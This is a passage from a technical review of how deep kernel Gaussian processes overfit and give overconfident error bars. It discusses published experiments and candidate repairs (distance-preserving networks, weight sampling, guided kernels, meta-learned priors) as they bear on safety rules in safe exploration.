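*Wild extrapolation* is a fault in the posterior mean, which swings to values the data do not support. Ober and colleagues saw this outside the range of their 200 readings, in the same fits that had near-perfect correlations. The two faults can occur together because a highly correlated kernel needs a large amplitude to fit readings that differ. Suppose two noise-free readings are 1 and 0.5, and the network places their features at 0 and 0.1, with a lengthscale of 1. The fitted amplitude is 3.6, and the model extends the steep slope between the readings in both directions. It predicts −1.4 for a setting whose feature is 0.5 and 3.0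 for one whose feature is −0.5. The second prediction has a standard deviation of 0.69, so its lower bound is 1.6, and the rule permits that setting on the basis of a prediction three times the highest reading.

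## How large is the overfitting in experiments?

In the worst published results, a deep kernel's typical test error was between three and twelve times its predicted standard deviation. The gap depends heavily on how the researchers trained the network, and plain neural networks were sometimes worse. Most of the evidence comes from the 2021 study by Ober and colleagues, who tested deep kernels on a one-dimensional problem, five tabular datasets and several image datasets. That study and the later ones measured how well deep kernels predict or optimise, but none ran a safety rule on a deep kernel and counted the unsafe trials.

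### Reading a log likelihood

Unlike the root mean squared error, the *log likelihood* of test data depends on the error bars. It is the log loss from the terrain benchmark with the sign reversed, so higher is better. If a prediction misses by 0.4, the log likelihood is −0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.4 and −47.7 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The squared error is 0.16 in both cases.

The log likelihood also gives a rough estimate of how overconfident a model is. If all its predictions had the same standard deviation $s$, we could calculate $s$ from the average log likelihood and the root mean squared error. The ratios of error to standard deviation in this section are estimated this way and are not published figures. A ratio of 3.5 would be serious for a safety rule because, if the errors were Gaussian and centred on zero, the true value would fall below a lower bound with $\beta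 = 2$ about 28 per cent of the time, instead of the 2.3 per cent expected at a ratio of 1.

### The one-dimensional problem

The 200 readings on which the deep kernel gave near-perfect correlations and extrapolated wildly came from a standard test problem. Ober and colleagues used a network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and two outputs, smaller than the one the inventors of deep kernel learning proposed for a data set of this size. A squared-exponential kernel gave a smooth fit with no sign of overfitting, while the deep kernel's fit was jagged.

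The team then trained a plain network with the same layers, learning rate and 10,000 training steps, but replaced the marginal likelihood with the mean squared error. The plain network also overfitted, but less. This is surprising because adding a Gaussian process to a network is supposed to reduce overfitting.

Training the deep kernel was also unstable. In five runs, the marginal likelihood jumped repeatedly and often settled at different values. A learning rate ten times lower helped only slightly. Because the fit depends on the starting weights, two engineers who each trained the model once on the same data could get different safe sets. However, the evidence from this problem is plots of a single data set, without test scores.

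### Five tables of data

The test scores come from five public regression data sets called Boston, Energy, Kin40k, Power and Protein. Ober and colleagues split each 20 times into 90 per cent for training and 10 per cent for testing. They rescaled the outputs so that always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

They trained each network in two ways. *Full-batch* training uses all the readings at every step, while *minibatch* training uses a small random subset. The table shows the results for Boston and Energy, where each minibatch had 32 readings. It gives the log marginal likelihood per reading, or a lower bound on it where the model uses an approximation. Plain networks have no marginal likelihood.

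| Data set | Model | Marginal likelihood | Training log likelihood | Test log likelihood | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Squared-exponential kernel | −1.66 | −0.34 | −0.33 | 0.37 |
| | Plain network, full batch | – | 2.28 | −132.41 | 0.39 |
| | Plain network, minibatch | – | 0.93 | −5.61 | 0.34 |
| | Deep kernel, full batch | 2.47 | 2.72 | −67.55 | 0.41 |
| | Deep kernel, minibatch | 0.47 | 0.57 | −1.12 | 0.35 |
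| Energy | Squared-exponential kernel | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| | Plain network, full batch | – | 2.55 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| | Plain network, minibatch | – | 2.31 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| | Deep kernel, full batch | 3.01 | 3.15 | −2.63 | 0.05 |
| | Deep kernel, minibatch | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 0.04 |

On the Boston dataset, the full-batch deep kernel predicted almost as accurately as the squared-exponential kernel, with an error of 0.41 compared with 0.37, but its test log likelihood was −67.55 compared with −0.33. Its typical error was about 12 times the standard deviation it predicted.

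On the Energy dataset, the full-batch deep kernel was four times as accurate as the squared-exponential kernel but had a much lower test log likelihood. The deep kernel's typical error was about 3.5 times its predicted standard deviation. An engineer who compared only the errors would choose the deep kernel, although the squared-exponential kernel had far more reliable error bars.

The full-batch deep kernel had the highest marginal likelihood on four of the five data sets, all except Kin40k. It had the lowest test log likelihood of the five models on Energy, Power and Protein. On these data sets, choosing a model by marginal likelihood would often have selected the one with the worst error bars.

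The comparison with plain networks is less one-sided here than on the one-dimensional problem. With full batches, the deep kernel had a lower test log likelihood than the plain network on Energy, Power and Protein, but a higher one on Boston and Kin40k. On Boston, the plain network's typical error was about 16 times its standard deviation. This is partly because the team gave each plain network a single noise level, estimated from its training errors, so a network that fits its training data almost perfectly gets very narrow error bars everywhere.

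The base kernel might be partly to blame. Ober and colleagues put a squared-exponential kernel on top of every network, and Karvonen and Oates warn that this kernel can have a very small variance even in large gaps between the data. But when the same kernel was used on the original inputs, without a network, its training and test log likelihoods were nearly equal on all five data sets. The kernel therefore did not cause the overconfidence by itself, although it may have made the problem worse once a network had rearranged the inputs. Repeating the tests with a Matérn base kernel would have settled the matter, but the study did not do this.

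### Why small batches helped

Minibatch training raised the deep kernel's test log likelihood on all five data sets. On Energy, the log likelihood rose from −2.63 to 1.22, the best result of any model. Ober and colleagues conclude that deep kernels succeed in practice mainly because random batches limit overfitting, not because of a better marginal likelihood.

The Boston and Energy results do not isolate this effect, because the team changed the inference method as well as the batch size. The full-batch version used exact inference, while the minibatch version summarised the data with 100 *inducing points*, a small set of representative inputs that reduces the computation needed. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that inducing points may already keep deep kernels from becoming overconfident, and that this could explain why dropout (randomly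 switching off parts of a network) did not improve the uncertainty estimates of the deep kernels it tested.

Both versions used 1,000 inducing points on the three larger data sets, so these results isolate the effect of minibatches. Minibatches still raised the test log likelihood, from −1.86 to −1.29 on Protein and from −0.02 to 0.16 on Power, even though the bound on the marginal likelihood got worse. Batch size therefore matters by itself, and the Protein result suggests that inducing points alone do not protect enough against overfitting. On Kin40k, the test log likelihood rose from 1.33 to 1.73, but the bound improved too, so the full-batch version may simply have needed more training.

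Even with minibatches, the deep kernel had a lower test log likelihood than the squared-exponential kernel on Boston and Protein. A safe explorer may have only 20 or 30 readings, fewer than the 32 in one of the team's minibatches. The experiments do not show whether even smaller batches would help with so few readings.

### Faces and photographs

Ober and colleagues also trained deep kernels to estimate people's ages from photographs. They trained on 20,000 face images and tested on 3,708. They used a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, and fed its ten outputs to the kernel as features.

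They first trained a plain network. They then replaced its last layer with a Gaussian process and fitted the process with the network's weights frozen. Finally, they trained the network and the Gaussian process together. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard errors for the test log likelihood.

| Model | Batch size | Training log likelihood | Test log likelihood | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
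| Plain network | 100 | 1.81 | −48.73 ± 1.64 | 0.40 |
| Deep kernel, network frozen | 100 | 1.16 | −7.55 ± 3.42 | 0.31 |
| Deep kernel, trained together | 100 | 1.20 | −4.74 ± 1.35 | 0.38 |
| Deep kernel, network frozen | 200 | 0.82 | −5.36 ± 4.78 | 0.23 |
| Deep kernel, trained together | 200 | 1.60 | −10.43 ± 2.94 | 0.34 |

When the team doubled the batch size, the jointly trained kernel's training log likelihood rose from 1.20 to 1.60, but its test log likelihood fell from −4.74 to −10.43. Its test error improved from 0.38 to 0.34, so the fall in test log likelihood came from worse error bars. The typical error grew from about 3.5 to about 5 times the predicted standard deviation.

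The deep kernel still had far better error bars than the plain network, whose typical error was about ten times its predicted standard deviation. Of these two models, the deep kernel is the better choice at either batch size. The results support the claim that a deep kernel overfits, but not that a plain network is generally safer.

Three runs are too few to measure the effect of batch size precisely, and the standard errors are large. The pattern was clearer in a repeat of the experiment with randomly cropped and flipped training images. When the batch size doubled, the jointly trained kernel's test log likelihood fell from −0.76 ± 0.03 to −1.55 ± 0.17. But the plain network's score also fell, from −1.22 to −2.72, so larger batches can also harm a network that has no marginal likelihood to overfit.

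An experiment with five features instead of ten tests the effect of training on the marginal likelihood more directly. With the network frozen, the deep kernel had almost the same log likelihood on the training images (0.38) as on the test images (0.37). After joint training, these figures were 1.18 and −2.61. Results for frozen networks with ten or more features varied much more from run to run, so this comparison may not hold for them.

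The team found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they raised the batch size from 100 to 500, the jointly trained kernel's accuracy stayed at 79 per cent but its test log likelihood fell from −1.13 to −1.45. On the photographs it classified wrongly, the typical probability it gave to the correct class fell from about 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. The kernel's test log likelihood was higher than the plain network's at both batch sizes. Without a pretrained network, the deep kernel reached only 63 per cent accuracy.

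On 5,000 handwritten digits, the team compared a frozen network with one they kept training on an approximate marginal likelihood. The network they kept training overfitted significantly. The frozen network had a higher training loss but the best test accuracy, by a small margin.

### Small data sets

*Meta-Learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato, 2022) tested deep kernels with 16 to 256 readings, which is closer to the amount of data in safe exploration. Each task was to predict how strongly molecules act on a particular protein. The table gives average ranks among eight methods over 111 tasks, where 1 is best.

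| Method | 16 readings | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kernel trained on the task alone | 4.42 | 5.16 | 5.63 | 6.10 | 6.35 |
| Gaussian process on molecular fingerprints | 4.23 | 4.14 | 3.87 | 3.37 | 3.07 |
| Deep kernel with a network trained on other tasks | 2.12 | 1.86 | 1.68 | 1.74 | 1.36 |

A molecular fingerprint is a list of the chemical fragments in a molecule. A Gaussian process that used only fingerprints ranked above the deep kernel at every size, even though the deep kernel used both the fingerprints and the network's features. The best method learned its network from thousands of related tasks and fitted only the base kernel's few parameters to the new task.

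The gap in rank between the deep kernel and the fingerprint model grew with more readings, which is surprising if overfitting is the whole explanation. But a method's rank can get worse while its predictions improve, if other methods improve faster. The ranks are consistent with overfitting, but they measure only the accuracy of the predicted means, so they do not show that the error bars were too narrow.

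One test in the same study does measure error bars. The team fitted ordinary Gaussian processes to features from several frozen networks, using 32 or 64 molecules from four new design problems. In a materials problem, the average log loss was 1.09 with fingerprints, 7.25 with features from a network that had learned to predict many molecular properties at once, and 1.00 with features from the best method in the table. Freezing a network therefore does not guarantee good error bars, because their quality depends on what the network learned beforehand. Even the best method did slightly worse than fingerprints on one of the four problems.

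A newer study shows that pretraining can work well. Zakirov and Tkačik (2025), in *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes*, predicted how 86 nerve cells in a mouse's retina respond to natural images. They trained a network on 490 simulated cells derived from a theory of how the retina encodes images, then froze its weights. For each real cell, they fitted a linear layer and a Gaussian process to its recordings.

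The resulting kernel predicted the responses more accurately than a squared-exponential kernel or a convolutional network across a wide range of sample sizes. With eight or fewer readings, a simpler model did better because there were too few data to fit even the linear layer. With the full training set of 1,452 images, the deep kernel also had a better log loss than the squared-exponential kernel. This shows that a deep kernel can have good error bars, but not that it has them after a handful of readings.

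### Tuning an electron microscope

Optimisation is closer to safe exploration than prediction is, because both use the model to choose which data to collect. Ma, Zeltmann and colleagues (2024), in *Emittance Minimization for Aberration Correction II*, used a deep kernel to tune the magnets and lenses of an electron microscope and reduce the spread that imperfect lenses add to the beam. They compared the deep kernel with squared-exponential and Matérn kernels in a simulated microscope with six controls, over 20 repetitions, starting each search with ten random settings.

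The deep kernel did worse than the other two kernels at first and better later. Ma and colleagues explain that the network overfits when it has few observations, and that its flexibility becomes useful as the data accumulate. This is plausible, but they did not test it by measuring the error bars. They compared the kernels only in simulation, although they also used their method to tune real microscopes.

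A poor start does little harm when a bad setting only blurs an image. In safe exploration, one bad decision can end the experiment, and the model has the fewest readings at the start. The deep kernel also searched the settings more widely than the stationary kernels, which tended to get stuck near local optima. Ma and colleagues attribute this difference to the deep kernel's ability to learn correlations between settings that are far apart. In a safety model, such a correlation could lead the model to certify a distant, untested setting as safe.

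Counting unsafe trials would measure this risk, as it would for the other non-stationary kernels. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* reports this count for SafeOpt with stationary kernels of different widths, including unsuitable ones. With the correct kernel, a large enough norm bound and noise-free readings, SafeOpt had no safety violations.

### The record of successful uses

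In their 2025 reply, Wilson and colleagues point out that deep kernels are widely used in fields such as biological sequence design, materials science, autonomous vehicles, healthcare and poverty prediction from satellite images. They say that minibatches are often unnecessary and that full-batch training regularly works well, even when data arrive one at a time and the data set is small. They add that the best way to train a deep kernel depends on the network, the data and the application.

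This record shows that deep kernels can be useful despite overfitting. But an application can succeed with accurate predictions alone, and the list does not compare stated uncertainties with actual errors. The reply also cites evidence that a modified marginal likelihood improves deep kernels, especially on smaller data sets, which suggests that the usual objective can be a poor choice for those data sets.

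For the claim about small data sets, the reply cites *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023). Wilson is an author of both papers and of the original method. The study compared deep kernels with a standard Gaussian process with a Matérn-5/2 kernel, and with several kinds of Bayesian neural network, which treat a network's weights as uncertain. It measured the best value each model found within a limited number of trials.

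Li and colleagues describe deep kernels as "relatively competitive" overall. The deep kernel matched the standard Gaussian process on the artificial test problems Branin and BraninCurrin. It seemed to do poorly on highly non-stationary problems such as the Ackley function, which has many local optima. This is disappointing because the method's appeal is that it can learn uneven smoothness. No model was best on most problems. Deep ensembles did relatively poorly, although Tian and colleagues had found them useful for mapping feasibility boundaries.

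Li and colleagues also tested infinitely wide Bayesian neural networks, which are equivalent to Gaussian processes with a fixed non-stationary kernel. These did slightly worse than standard Gaussian processes on the artificial problems, many of which had few inputs, but surprisingly well on problems with many inputs. The team concludes that a strong prior from a network's architecture helped more on these high-input problems than features learned from the data. This kernel has no network weights to fit, so it avoids the overfitting that comes from training them on a few readings.

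## Which repairs make a deep kernel's variance more trustworthy?

On a plateau, a safety rule needs a kernel whose error bar widens just beyond the last safe reading. Researchers usually judge repairs to deep kernels by average scores on test data from the same source as the training data, but a repair can improve that score without changing the error bar at an untried setting. The plateau readings don't show how the network should map the settings beyond them, so a wider error bar there has to come from another source, such as a constraint on the network or data from other machines.

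### Networks that preserve distances

A network can't give two settings the same feature if it has to keep them a minimum distance apart. A *two-sided Lipschitz constraint* sets that minimum, along with a maximum:

$$L_1\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|w_\theta(x)-w_\theta(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x-x'\|, \qquad 0 < L_1 \le L_2.$$

The lower half prevents feature collapse. With a squared-exponential kernel of lengthscale $\ell$ on the features, it caps the correlation between two settings at

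$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{L_1^2\,\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which is below 1 whenever the settings differ. The upper half stops the network from pulling nearby settings far apart. It doesn't prevent collapse, because a network that maps every setting to the same point also satisfies it.

In 2020, Liu and colleagues combined two techniques for this purpose in a method called SNGP, and van Amersfoort and colleagues applied them to deep kernels a year later. The first is the *residual layer*, which adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, so its output is $h(x) = x + r(x)$. The second is *spectral normalisation*, which limits how much the correction can stretch distances. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. After each training step, the algorithm estimates this norm and scales the matrix down if it exceeds a chosen cap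 $c$.

If the correction stretches distances by at most $c < 1$, the triangle inequality gives

$$(1-c)\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x-x'\|.$$

For $m$ layers, the limits become $(1-c)^m$ and $(1+c)^m$. A cliff makes it hard to choose $c$, because the network must stretch distances strongly at the edge and leave them unchanged on the plateau. The table shows what a five-layer network can do at several values of $c$. The last column gives the worst case in the running example, with one noise-free reading of 1 at $x = 0$ and a lengthscale of 1 on the features.

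| Cap $c$ | Range of slopes | Largest ratio between local lengthscales | Smallest possible standard deviation at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 to 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 to 2.5 | 7.6 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 to 7.6 | 243 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 | 0.00001 to 25 | 2.5 million | 0.000003 |

The earlier warp made the lengthscale five times shorter beyond the edge. A five-layer network needs a cap of at least 0.16 to do the same. Raising the cap allows a steeper cliff but weakens the protection against collapse, and at 0.9 almost none remains.

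Even the strictest cap in the table doesn't guarantee a safe verdict. In its worst case, the lower confidence bound at 0.3 is 0.63, so the rule permits the step to a setting where the true value is −1. With a cap of 0.2, the engineer would have to hold the feature lengthscale below about 0.21 to forbid the step for every network that satisfies the constraint. Wherever the network leaves distances unchanged, the engineer could then use a single reading of 1 to certify only the settings within 0.1 of it, compared with 0.47 at a lengthscale of 1. The engineer would also have to keep the lengthscale fixed, since fitting it to flat readings can make it grow without limit and undo the constraint's effect.

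Preserving distances perfectly doesn't prevent overconfidence either. A network that returns its input unchanged satisfies both halves of the constraint with $L_1 = L_2 = 1$, and the deep kernel becomes an ordinary stationary one. After readings of 1 at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, that kernel gave a standard deviation of 0.0024 at 0.3. The constraint can stop a network from making the base kernel's extrapolation much worse, but it can't correct overconfidence that comes from the base kernel itself.

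The lower half also rules out some useful networks. No network can satisfy it if the features have fewer dimensions than the inputs, so it excludes networks that compress many settings into two features. If a machine's safety depends only on the sum of two parameters, the constraint also prevents the network from learning this, so the model needs extra experiments.

*Guided Deep Kernel Learning* (Achituve, Chechik and Fetaya, 2023) compared the constrained deep kernel of van Amersfoort and colleagues with a standard one, and often found the two equivalent. On CIFAR-10, both had a test log likelihood of −0.19. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the constrained kernel had a log likelihood of −0.98 and an accuracy of 76.4 per cent, compared with −0.94 and 77.9 per cent for the standard kernel. The constrained kernel's worst calibration error was smaller, at 0.16 compared with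 0.24. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the kernels behave far from the data, where the constraint should matter most.

Achituve and colleagues add that the method requires residual connections and may depend heavily on how well the algorithm estimates the spectral norm. The usual method, power iteration, approaches the true norm from below, so a network can exceed its cap if the algorithm stops too early. Ober and colleagues note that the user still has to tune such constraints on validation data, but a safe explorer has none beyond the plateau.

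*Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* still uses the constraint, in a model that predicts many quantities at once. One of its data sets, on climate, has more than 10,000 outputs. Each output has its own learned vector, which a residual network combines with the input to produce a feature. The distance between features determines the correlation between any two outputs at any two inputs. A robot with several safety functions, such as motor current and clearance from an obstacle, could use such a model. But if the network gave these two outputs nearly the same features, the model would treat a safe current as evidence of safe clearance.

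The paper reports that a suitable cap was important for good predictions on new data. Its networks have about five layers of about ten units, so spectral normalisation often adds negligible computation. The paper states only the upper limit, $(1+c)^m$, but the lower limit follows from the residual layers if the cap is below 1.

### Averaging over network weights

Training normally picks one set of weights, although many others would fit the readings equally well. A *fully Bayesian* deep kernel puts a prior on the weights, draws many sets from the posterior, and averages their predictions. The variance then includes the differences between the networks' predictions, just as the variance of a deep Gaussian process includes the differences between sampled warps.

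Ober and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows gradients to make large moves through the space of weights, to sample the network's weights on the one-dimensional data set where the trained deep kernel had near-perfect correlations and wild extrapolation. The jagged fit and the overconfidence disappeared, even on a smaller subset of the readings. The error bars stayed narrow inside the data but were wider outside it than those of a squared-exponential kernel, which is the correct kernel for this problem.

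This experiment is more relevant to a safety rule than most tests of deep kernels, because it shows the error bars just beyond the readings. But it plots only one problem, with one input, and the width of the error bars depends on the prior for the weights.

The small network from the earlier example, $w(x) = x + a\max(0, x-0.2)$, shows how much. The weight $a$ has no effect on readings at or below 0.2, so training leaves it at its starting value, while sampling leaves it spread over its whole prior. The table gives the averaged prediction at 0.3 for a Gaussian prior on $a$ with mean 0 and a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1.

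| Prior standard deviation of $a$ | Readings of 1 at | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Step to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.34 | permitted |
| 5 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.51 | −0.15 | forbidden |
| 5 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.69 | permitted |

After three readings, the prior standard deviation would have to be about 10 for the rule to forbid the step. Sampling removes the risk of a bad starting value, but the engineer still has to consider steep networks plausible before seeing any evidence of a cliff.

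Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs the gradient over all the readings at every step, which is too slow for large image collections, so Ober and colleagues used *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* for those. This method trains on small batches as usual but adds random noise to each update, so the weights keep moving among good solutions instead of converging to one. The table compares normal training with sampling, using batches of 100 images. The normally trained deep kernel started from a pretrained network. *Calibration error* is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

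| Data | Measure | Plain network, trained | Deep kernel, trained | Plain network, sampled | Deep kernel, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages from faces | Test error | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| | Test log likelihood | −48.73 | −4.74 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 79% | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| | Test log likelihood | −2.05 | −1.13 | −1.89 | −1.11 |
| | Log likelihood on wrong answers | −8.87 | −5.24 | −8.78 | −4.94 |
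| | Calibration error | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

On the faces, the deep kernel's typical error was about 3.5 times its predicted standard deviation without sampling and about equal to it with sampling. Sampling helped the plain network just as much, and the difference between 0.39 and 0.42 is within the standard errors. On CIFAR-10, sampling barely changed the deep kernel, which already had much better uncertainty estimates than the plain network. The evidence that sampling improves error bars is therefore strong on the faces but weak on CIFAR-10. Both tests again used held-out images of the same kind as the training images.

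Langevin sampling adds little to the training time, but the user has to store many networks and run all of them for each prediction. In their reply to Ober and colleagues, Wilson and colleagues agree that full sampling could help but warn that it takes a lot of computation, because the exact marginal likelihood doesn't split into a separate term for each reading. With the 20 or 30 readings of a typical safe exploration, that computation is small. Sampling thousands of weights reliably after every experiment is likely to be harder.

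An approximation that takes less computation is to use dropout during prediction and average the results. Ober and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Tran and colleagues in which this improved the calibration of deep kernels.

### Changing the schedule or the objective

Small batches and frozen networks are both easy to try, but whether one helps depends on whether the other is also used. The table gives test log likelihoods from Ober and colleagues for pretrained networks that they either froze or kept training jointly with the Gaussian process. The larger batch size was 200 for faces and 500 for CIFAR-10.

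| Data | Frozen, batch of 100 | Joint, batch of 100 | Frozen, larger batch | Joint, larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, cropped and flipped | −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.63 | −1.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.14 | −1.13 | −1.07 | −1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, cropped and flipped | −0.68 | −0.64 | −0.67 | −0.84 |

Joint training was slightly better with small batches and clearly worse with larger ones. The batch size is therefore another parameter to tune, and a safe explorer with 20 readings can't vary it much. Freezing the network avoids the problem because the marginal likelihood can no longer change the features. But if the engineer pretrains the network on the same plateau readings, that training does not separate the plateau from the settings beyond it.

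Wilson and colleagues also suggest *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. But the full-batch deep kernels that Ober and colleagues tested on tabular data overfitted despite having a small amount of it. In a network without residual layers, smaller weights also bring the features closer together, which makes collapse harder to prevent.

A different option is to change the objective. The *conditional marginal likelihood*, which Lotfi and colleagues proposed in 2022, sets aside the first $m$ readings and scores only how well the model predicts the rest from them:

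$$\log p(y_{m+1},\dots,y_n \mid y_1,\dots,y_m) = \log p(y_1,\dots,y_n) - \log p(y_1,\dots,y_m).$$

The ordinary marginal likelihood also penalises a kernel for predicting the first few readings badly, when the model has almost no data. Wilson and colleagues explain that this penalty can lead to rejecting a kernel that would predict well after seeing some data. Their reply cites an improvement on smaller data sets from a modified objective that addresses this problem. Wilson also co-wrote the 2022 paper.

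On a plateau, however, the new objective favours the same overcorrelation as the old one. Suppose the amplitude is 1, the engineer has two noise-free readings of 1, and the kernel gives them a correlation of $r$. Leaving out a constant, the log probability of the second reading given the first is

$$-\tfrac12\log(1-r^2) - \frac{1-r}{2(1+r)}.$$

This is −0.5 at $r = 0$, 0.80 at $r = 0.9$ and 1.96 at $r = 0.99$, and it grows without bound as $r$ approaches 1. The objective rewards a kernel for predicting plateau readings from other plateau readings, and a kernel that treats all settings as identical does this perfectly.

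Achituve and colleagues tested a related objective. They repeatedly split the readings at random and trained a deep kernel to predict each reading in one part from the other part. On three small tabular datasets, it predicted accurately but was overconfident, like a deep kernel trained in the usual way. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result that Wilson and colleagues cite, because the two objectives differ in detail, but it shows that scoring held-out readings isn't enough to prevent overconfidence.

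### Borrowing uncertainty from an infinitely wide network

Achituve and colleagues solve this by adding a second model as a guide. The guide is an infinitely wide neural network with random weights, which is equivalent to a Gaussian process. Its kernel follows from a calculation that starts from the inputs and adds one layer at a time:

$$k^{(1)}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x^\top x'}{d}, \qquad k^{(l+1)}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(f(x))\,\phi(f(x'))\big].$$

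Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $\phi$ is the network's activation function, and the expectation is over a Gaussian process $f$ with the previous layer's kernel. The formula has no weights to train, only the two variances $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$, so the guide is much less prone to overfitting. The guide often predicts worse than a trained network, so Achituve and colleagues don't use it alone.

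At each training step, they split the readings at random into two parts. The deep kernel and the guide both condition on the first part and predict the second. Write $q$ for the deep kernel's prediction of the function value $f_*$ at a held-out setting, $p$ for the guide's, and $y_*$ for the reading there. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p(y_* \mid f_*)\big] + \beta_{\text{KL}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big[q(f_*)\,\|\,p(f_*)\big].$$

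The first term pulls the prediction towards the reading. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $q$ is from $p$, and it grows without limit as the deep kernel's error bar shrinks to zero. The user balances the two terms with $\beta_{\text{KL}}$, which is separate from the $\beta$ in the safety rule. Setting $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ to zero removes the guide's effect, while a very large value makes the deep kernel copy the guide, including its mistakes.

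The balance matters a great deal when measurements are precise. If the guide has standard deviation $\sigma_p$ and the noise variance $\lambda$ is fixed, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best standard deviation for the deep kernel at that setting:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_q^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_p^2} + \frac{1}{\beta_{\text{KL}}\,\lambda}.$$

For example, if the guide's standard deviation is 0.6 and the noise standard deviation is 0.1, the deep kernel's target standard deviation is only 0.099 at $\beta_{\text{KL}} = 1$, but 0.28 at $\beta_{\text{KL}} = 10$ and 0.51 at $\beta_{\text{KL}} = 100$. An engineer with a precise sensor who keeps $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ at 1 would therefore train the kernel towards narrow error bars even where the guide's standard deviation is large.

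In published tests on three small tabular data sets, the guided kernel was about as accurate as the best alternative and much less prone to overfitting. On one of them, the Boston data, the standard deep kernel had a test log likelihood of about −550. Further tests used 50 to 800 training examples from CIFAR-10 and from two regression data sets with many input variables. The guided kernel had the best score or one close to it at every size, for both accuracy and log likelihood.

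On CIFAR-10, the guided deep kernel had the best calibration with 200 or more examples. With fewer, the guide alone, an infinitely wide network, was better calibrated. A safe explorer usually has far fewer than 200 readings, so an engineer who cares most about error bars could reasonably use the guide alone and accept less accurate predictions.

With the full image collections, the gains over the standard deep kernel were small but consistent. The log likelihood rose from −0.19 to −0.17 on CIFAR-10 and from −0.94 to −0.89 on CIFAR-100, while the average calibration error fell from 0.03 to 0.01 and from 0.08 to 0.06. Computing the guide's kernel for every pair of examples can take a lot of computation, but the user can do it once before training. Predictions are as fast as those of any deep kernel, and the method works with any network design.

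For a safety decision, the main limitation is that the loss compares the deep kernel with the guide only at measured settings. Holding out some readings does train the deep kernel to predict across gaps. With readings at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, for example, it sometimes has to predict the reading at 0.2 from the other two. But it never has to match the guide at 0.3, even though the guide has a prediction there and the comparison wouldn't need a reading.

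### Learning a prior from related machines

*Meta-learning* uses data from earlier, related tasks to build a prior for a new one. An engineer might have records from the same robot carrying different loads, or from other robots of the same model. These records can include drops that the engineer hasn't yet reached on the current machine. In *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues warn that existing meta-learning methods often give overconfident uncertainty estimates, and propose F-PACOH to prevent this. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) adapted F-PACOH to safe exploration.

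The prior is a Gaussian process whose mean and kernel are both neural networks. With $n$ earlier data sets, the $i$th containing $T_i$ readings, training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(-\frac{1}{T_i}\log p_\theta(\mathbf{y}_i) + \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{n\,T_i}\right)\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf X}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[\rho_\theta(\mathbf X)\,\|\,\rho(\mathbf X)\big]\Big]\right).$$

The first term is the marginal likelihood of each data set under the learned prior $\rho_\theta$. The second compares $\rho_\theta$ with a simple fallback $\rho$, a Gaussian process with zero mean and a squared-exponential kernel. The algorithm compares them at inputs $\mathbf X$ that it draws at random from the whole domain, so the second term penalises overcorrelation at settings that have no readings, which none of the training objectives above does.

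For example, a fallback kernel with lengthscale 0.2 gives two settings 0.3 apart a correlation of 0.32. If the learned and fallback priors both have mean 0 and amplitude 1, the penalty is 0.57 for a learned correlation of 0.9, 1.66 for 0.99, and 2.81 for 0.999. The penalty grows without limit as the learned correlation approaches 1, which counteracts the gain in marginal likelihood from overcorrelation.

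The penalty's weight falls as the engineer gains more data sets. With 20 readings in each, the weight is 0.51 for four data sets and 0.10 for a hundred. With few data sets, the learned prior stays close to the fallback, so its error bars depend on the fallback's lengthscale and amplitude.

Rothfuss and colleagues choose these two numbers by testing them on the earlier data. They fit the model to the first $t$ readings of a data set, predict the remaining ones, and repeat this for every $t$ and every data set. For 20 confidence levels between 80 and 100 per cent, they check whether each interval contains at least the stated share of the remaining readings. Among the pairs that pass every check, they choose the one with the smallest average standard deviation.

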